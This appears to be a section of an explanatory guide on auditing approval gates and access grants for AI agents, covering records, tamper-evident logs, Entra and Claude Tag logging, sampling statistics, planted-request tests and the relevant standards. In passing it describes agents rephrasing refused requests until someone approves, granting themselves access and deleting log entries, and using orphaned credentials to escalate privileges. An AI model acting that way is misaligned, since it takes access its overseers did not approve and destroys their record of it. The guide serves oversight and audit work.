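Ordinary code should decide which requests meet the criteria, using the permissions and data labels in the company's own systems. If the AI reviewer decided, a misleading request could cause it to conclude that no person needed to look. The reviewer can add requests to the sales manager's list but should not be able to remove them.

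## How are approval gates audited?

Months after the sales manager or a piece of software approved the finance agent's access, somebody may ask who approved it and whether the agent got only what the approval covered. They can answer most of this from good records, but a grant that bypassed the process may have left no record.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an agent to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements end to end.

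### What the record of one grant should contain

For the finance agent's request, a complete record might look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Who needed access, and why | The finance team's agent, to match 1,140 invoices to orders by 15 January |
| What the agent drafted | Read orders, refunds and customers until 31 March |
| What the person changed | The analyst removed customers and moved the end date to 22 January |
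| Who submitted it | The analyst, 4 January, 10:12 |
| What the approver saw | A saved copy of the screen, including the 14 members of the finance channel |
| Decision | Approved by the sales manager, 5 January, 09:40 |
| Resulting permission | Read orders and refunds, copied from the database's settings after the grant |
| End date | Due 22 January; removed 22 January, 00:05 |

The record keeps the agent's draft separate from the analyst's changes so that an auditor can trace a mistake. If the agent had been given access to the customers table, the auditor could see whether the agent requested it and the analyst missed it, or whether she added it herself. If the agent requested it, the auditor would have a reason to look at the agent's other drafts.

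The record includes the screen the approver saw because the facts can change after the decision. The finance channel may have thirty members by June, but the sales manager should answer for the fourteen he saw when he decided. The record of the permission should come from the database rather than the provisioning service's success message, which would be the same if the service had added the agent to a group with far wider access.

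Refused requests need records too. An agent could send a request, get a refusal, soften the wording and try again until somebody agreed. An auditor who read only the approved version would see nothing odd. If software made the decision, the record should also include the version of the rule in force at the time, because the rule may have changed since.

### Why the agent needs its own account and no way to edit the log

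If the finance agent ran under the analyst's login, the database log would show her account reading refunds, and nobody could prove whether she or the agent had run the query. The log would lack what security specialists call non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if that party denies it.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that giving agents a person's credentials has quickly become common and leaves gaps in accountability. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. An auditor could then use one search to find everything an agent did, and still learn whose task it was working on.

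The agent must also be unable to change the log, or it could grant itself access and then delete the evidence. The company should first deny the agent permission to write to the log. It can then store in each entry a digest of the previous one, which makes tampering by anyone else detectable. If someone alters entry 500, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every digest from entry 501 onwards. The company can guard against that by sending the newest digest every hour to a separate system that the log's administrators can't edit. If someone then rewrites those entries, an auditor who recomputes the chain will get a digest that doesn't match the stored copy. The method reveals altered and deleted entries, but not events that nobody logged.

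*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends using the log of the system that received the agent's call and treating the agent's own account of events as a claim, not evidence. A sales database, for example, records a query whether or not the agent's software does.

### What Claude Tag and Entra record

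Claude Tag's Activity page has three tabs, for scheduled work, the memory Claude has saved, and network events. An Owner can see who set up each scheduled task, but Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked".

Suppose a member of the finance channel asked Claude to read the refunds table on 9 March. The sales database's log shows that Claude's service account read it. To learn who asked, the auditor has to find the Slack thread from that time or read the session's transcript, which includes the prompts, Claude's responses, and its tool calls with their results. Transcripts are available only on the Enterprise plan, through the Compliance API.

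The network export fills only part of the gap. Anthropic describes it as best effort, so an auditor can use it as evidence that Claude made a request, but not to rule one out. Older exports are likely to have larger gaps, since in July Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* warned that the export left out all Git and MCP traffic.

When Claude works through a member's personal connectors, it uses her account, so its actions appear under her name. Anthropic treats direct messages the same way. As with a shared login, an auditor can't tell from the service's log which actions were hers and which were Claude's.

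None of the three tabs shows who added a connector or why. According to Anthropic, the Compliance API does record an admin's decision to approve or dismiss connector requests that members make elsewhere in Claude.

Entra keeps a fuller record of the approval itself. Microsoft's *View reports and logs in entitlement management* lists an audit event for each stage:

| What happened | Event in Entra's log |
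|---|---|
| Someone submitted a request | User requests access package assignment |
| The policy needed no approval | Auto approve access package assignment request |
| An approver agreed | Approve access package assignment request |
| An approver refused | Deny access package assignment request |
| Entra granted the access | Fulfill access package assignment |
| The access ended | Remove access package assignment |
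| An administrator skipped the request | Administrator directly assigns user to access package |

The event names refer only to users. To find agents, an auditor has to check the "agentType" field, which separates people and ordinary programs from agent identities and from user accounts that agents operate. Microsoft notes that its programming interface returns the value for those user accounts only if the query includes a special header, so an auditor who omits the header could miss some agents.

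These events start with the submission, so they don't include the agent's draft or the analyst's edits, and none of them records what the approver saw on screen. A company that wants these records has to save them in its own workflow. It also has to save what each access package contained on the day of the approval. If someone later adds a payroll table to the group behind the finance package, the old approval will appear to cover payroll.

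Entra keeps audit events for no more than 30 days unless the company copies them to longer-term storage, according to Microsoft's *Archive logs and reporting on entitlement management in Azure Monitor*. That is short for an investigation. TechRadar's article cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police. Anthropic said the tip went undetected for 72 days. A company that used Entra's default and took that long to notice a bad grant would have lost the record six weeks earlier.

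### Matching live permissions to approvals

In the most useful test, the auditor exports the existing permissions from each application and checks whether each one has a current approval.

Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 live grants, and 40 of them have no approval. The 4 percent rate has no margin of error because she checked every grant. When she traces the 40, she might find that administrators assigned 23 directly, 11 came from groups that an account had joined for another reason, and six are older than the approval process. The 23 direct assignments need the closest look. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions granted directly to agents, outside its access packages, have no expiry date and bypass approval.

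In many audits, the auditor instead samples approved tickets and checks that each has a requester, an approver and a reason. This can reveal careless paperwork, but it can't find any of the 40 grants, because none of them has a ticket. A review of requests would also have missed the self-grant that Kurtz described.

Microsoft has two tools that help with the search. One lists changes to application roles that didn't go through the request process, such as a role an administrator assigned by hand. The other finds accounts that someone created inside an application without going through Entra. The first tool relies on stored events, so it leaves out any role assigned before the company began storing those events. The auditor still needs a list of current permissions from the application itself.

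Matching a thousand grants takes minutes if every system stores the same request number, but it could take weeks if somebody has to compare names and dates by hand. In that case the auditor can take a random sample of the live grants. Suppose she checks 59 and finds an approval for each. If 5 percent of all grants lacked an approval, the chance of drawing 59 good ones in a row would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485

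That chance is just under 5 percent, so she can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. With 58 grants the chance would be slightly over 5 percent, so she needs a sample of at least 59.

This conclusion still allows for as many as 49 of the 1,000 grants to lack an approval. The company with 40 unapproved grants would get a clean sample of 59 about one time in twelve. If one of the 59 lacks an approval, the auditor can conclude only that the rate of unapproved grants is below about 7.8 percent. By the same formula, she would need a clean sample of 299 to conclude that the rate is below 1 percent.

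A sample of all grants may also contain very few that belong to agents. If agents hold 50 of the 1,000 grants, a sample of 59 will include about three of them on average. Finding no problems with those three gives the auditor almost no evidence about the other 47, so checking all 50 is a better use of her time.

### Who approved, and what does the grant allow?

Searching for requests with the same requester and approver catches the simplest kind of self-approval. It misses cases where one person uses two accounts, or where an agent submits a request under its own name and the analyst approves it, even though the agent and the analyst count as one party.

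The auditor also needs to compare roles as well as names, because Microsoft lets a whole group be an agent's sponsor in Entra, in which case every member has the sponsor's rights. If the company also names members of that group as approvers, one member can submit the finance agent's request and another can approve it, even though both are responsible for the same agent.

Direct assignments have no requester, so the search for matching names returns nothing even when an administrator assigns a package to an agent that she sponsors herself. The auditor should list these assignments separately and ask about each one.

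Someone may also have turned approval off temporarily. Microsoft publishes a query that lists each policy created or changed in the last 90 days to require no approval. If an administrator removed the approval requirement from the finance package's policy on Friday and restored it on Monday, the current settings would look correct, but the query would find the change. The query works only if the company was already storing its audit events.

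After confirming that the right person approved a grant, the auditor compares the approval with what the agent can actually do. The approval may cover reading two tables, while the agent's account also belongs to an old group that can delete them. The database's list of effective permissions should show this, but the list can be incomplete, so it is worth testing a sample of accounts by trying a few operations that the approval doesn't cover, such as reading payroll. PocketOS's token could delete storage, a permission its owner didn't know it had.

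### Trying to grant access from the agent's account

The auditor next tries to bypass the approval gate. In a copy of the company's systems, she uses the agent's credential to call the permission endpoint, as Vuppala's team does before release. A script should make the call to ensure that it reaches the application.

She should also try to write an approval into the workflow record, edit the log, and change any settings file that the graph search linked to the provisioning service. NIST warns that an agent may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain privileges. She should therefore repeat the attempts with every credential the agent can read.

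The gate passes if the application refuses every test call, the permissions stay the same and the refusals appear in the log. If any call succeeds, the company has a definite fault to fix. A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only the routes the auditor thought of and depends on how closely the test copy resembles the live system. Test systems often have looser or older permissions, so the auditor should export and compare both systems' permission settings before trusting either result.

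### Planted requests

A sales manager who approves every request within a minute would pass all the tests described so far. To find out whether approvers catch bad requests, the auditor can submit some she knows are improper and count the refusals. Anthropic ran a similar test on approvals of single actions by planting a dangerous command in each tester's session.

Suppose the auditor plants 20 improper requests over three months, and the approvers reject 14. The best estimate of their detection rate is 70 percent, but with only 20 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent, calculated by the standard exact method. The approvers might be missing anywhere from about one in eight improper requests to more than half.

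If approvers reject 17 of 20 planted requests the next quarter, that isn't yet good evidence of improvement, because a difference of three could easily be chance. With 70 rejections out of 100, the confidence interval would narrow to about 60 to 79 percent. Few companies can plant that many requests without annoying their approvers, but they can pool results from several quarters if the process hasn't changed. A company can run the same test on an AI reviewer with a thousand requests in an afternoon.

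The interval also assumes that the 20 decisions are independent. If one tired approver made all of them, the result reflects his performance more than the company's.

It helps to plant several kinds of fault. Suppose the 20 requests break down like this:

| Fault in the planted request | Planted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Write access for a task that only reads | 5 | 5 |
| Access for an agent whose project has ended | 5 | 5 |
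| Contractors in the channel who shouldn't see the data | 5 | 3 |
| Existing monthly totals would be enough | 5 | 1 |

Five requests are too few for a reliable rate in any row, but the last row suggests where to plant more. The approvers seem to be good at checking a request's form but bad at checking whether the access is needed. More reminders to read carefully probably wouldn't help much, but adding a link on the approval screen to the existing reports might.

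The auditor should give the provisioning service a private list of the planted requests' numbers, so that it doesn't grant access if an approver says yes to one. Someone senior outside the approvers' team should agree to the exercise. The approvers can know that planted requests exist, but not which ones they are or when they will come. If most of a week's queue is fake, the approvers will notice and read more closely than usual.

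She also needs some sound requests with known answers, because a manager who refuses everything would catch all 20 planted requests while stopping everyone's work. Punishing people for each miss will push them towards refusing sound requests.

### Expired access and periodic reviews

To check that access ends, the auditor takes the grants that were due to end last quarter and tries each permission from the account that held it. A removal event in the log isn't enough, because an account can receive the same resource through two packages, which the Entra reports can show. The finance agent could lose one package on 22 January and keep reading refunds through the other. A token that the agent obtained before the end date may also keep working until it expires.

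According to Microsoft, an agent's access package lapses on its end date if the sponsor does nothing. This is a good default because the agent loses access if its sponsor forgets about it. If permissions have no end date, a forgotten agent keeps its access, and the company has to rely on periodic access reviews.

Reviews can also catch access that stops being needed early, for example because a project is cancelled, but the earlier studies found that reviewers remove too little of it. *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* (Bawa, 2025), a Microsoft post, calls access reviews "often a checkbox exercise". The post announced the review agent, which Microsoft has since withdrawn. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) told customers that sponsors still had to do periodic reviews of their agents manually and that it planned more automation.

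Microsoft has since documented some of that automation in preview. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a policy that makes people reconfirm an agent at set intervals. Another policy notifies the owners of inactive agents after 60 days, disables the agents after 90 and deletes them after 455. This should clear out abandoned agents, but it won't affect a finance agent that runs every night and still holds a permission it last needed in January. Reviewers should therefore see when the agent last used each permission, not just when it last ran.

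Sponsors aren't always the best reviewers of an agent's access, because they may later be reviewing their own requests. For sensitive data, the data's owner should review the permission as well.

Companies should also save the results of each review. Since August 2025, Microsoft has made only the last twelve months of review data available, although the limit doesn't affect its audit logs. An auditor checking January 2026 reviews in March 2027 will need the company's own copy.

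### Which rules are binding?

No widely used law or standard sets out these tests for AI agents. Several older rules, some of them binding, cover parts of the tests.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management at companies whose shares trade on US exchanges to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Act doesn't mention agents or prescribe a way to approve access. But if an agent could change entries in the ledger, the auditor would want to know who approved that permission and whether anyone could get it without approval. The finance agent's read access to sales data matters less, unless the company relies on the agent's invoice check to catch errors in its reported revenue.

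Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding too, but only for high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

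The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An agent that matches invoices to orders is unlikely to fall into either group. An agent that screens job applicants will, but Article 14 covers people's oversight of the screening and doesn't require a person to approve each of the agent's requests for data.

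NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to apply to their systems. Private companies can adopt it voluntarily, or a contract may oblige them to. Two of its controls match principles from the start of this subject, and both belong to the baselines for systems where a breach would do moderate or severe harm:

- **AC-5, separation of duties.** The organisation has to identify which duties different people should hold, and set up access to match. NIST's explanatory text adds that those who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit function. The provisioning service's administrator therefore shouldn't run its log.
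- **AC-6, least privilege.** Users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", may have only the access their tasks require. An agent is such a process, although NIST wrote the control before companies had agents like these. An extension of AC-6 requires periodic reviews of privileges.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. No law requires one, but many business customers won't sign a contract without one. Criterion CC6.2 covers authorising new users before they get credentials and removing them when access should end. CC6.3 covers granting, changing and removing access, with attention to least privilege and separation of duties. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over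 a period. A customer who cares about agents' access should therefore ask for a Type 2 report and check that the agents' accounts were in scope.

NIST's 2026 work on agent identity is guidance, and most of it is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February for public comment. Its material on auditing consists of questions rather than requirements, including how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation but not untrusted agents from elsewhere.

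More than 600 responses came in. NIST then published the August blog post and October's ten principles. According to Biometric Update, the principles include a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a conference talk on 10 November, still called the demonstration project "planned". The final product will be a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

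NIST is also preparing supplements to SP 800-53, called overlays, that adapt its controls to AI. It has proposed one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The overlays could eventually matter more than the blog posts, since federal agencies and their contractors already use SP 800-53. Searches for the drafts may need the term "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI" following an executive order of September 2026.

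A company can tell its board that separation of duties and least privilege are established expectations and, in some settings, legal or contractual requirements. It can't claim to comply with a NIST standard for agent approvals, because NIST hasn't issued one.

### Measures that mislead

Companies often report how quickly they handle access requests. If the median time falls from two days to ten minutes, that helps the people waiting, but it could mean either that the forms became clearer or that the approvers stopped reading. Approval times are more useful for choosing which requests an auditor should read, such as a request for 40 tables that someone approved in four seconds.

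The number of approvals doesn't show how well a gate works. A company with 5,000 approvals in a year may have tight control, or it may be asking people to approve trivial things. NIST's August post warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals were supposed to provide. An auditor also can't tell careful approvers from careless ones by their approval rate.

A second approval adds no protection if the second approver just goes along with the first, so counting approvals, as some companies do, can overstate how safe a request is. Two approvers who each miss 30 percent of improper requests, as in the planted test, will together let through only 9 percent if they judge independently, but 30 percent if the second always follows the first. The auditor can check how independent they are by sending some planted requests through both stages and recording how often the second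 approver stops what the first let through.

Completion rates for periodic reviews can also mislead, because every manager could finish by clicking "confirm all". The auditor could instead add to the review a few permissions that managers should clearly remove, such as one for an agent whose project has ended, and count how many they approve.
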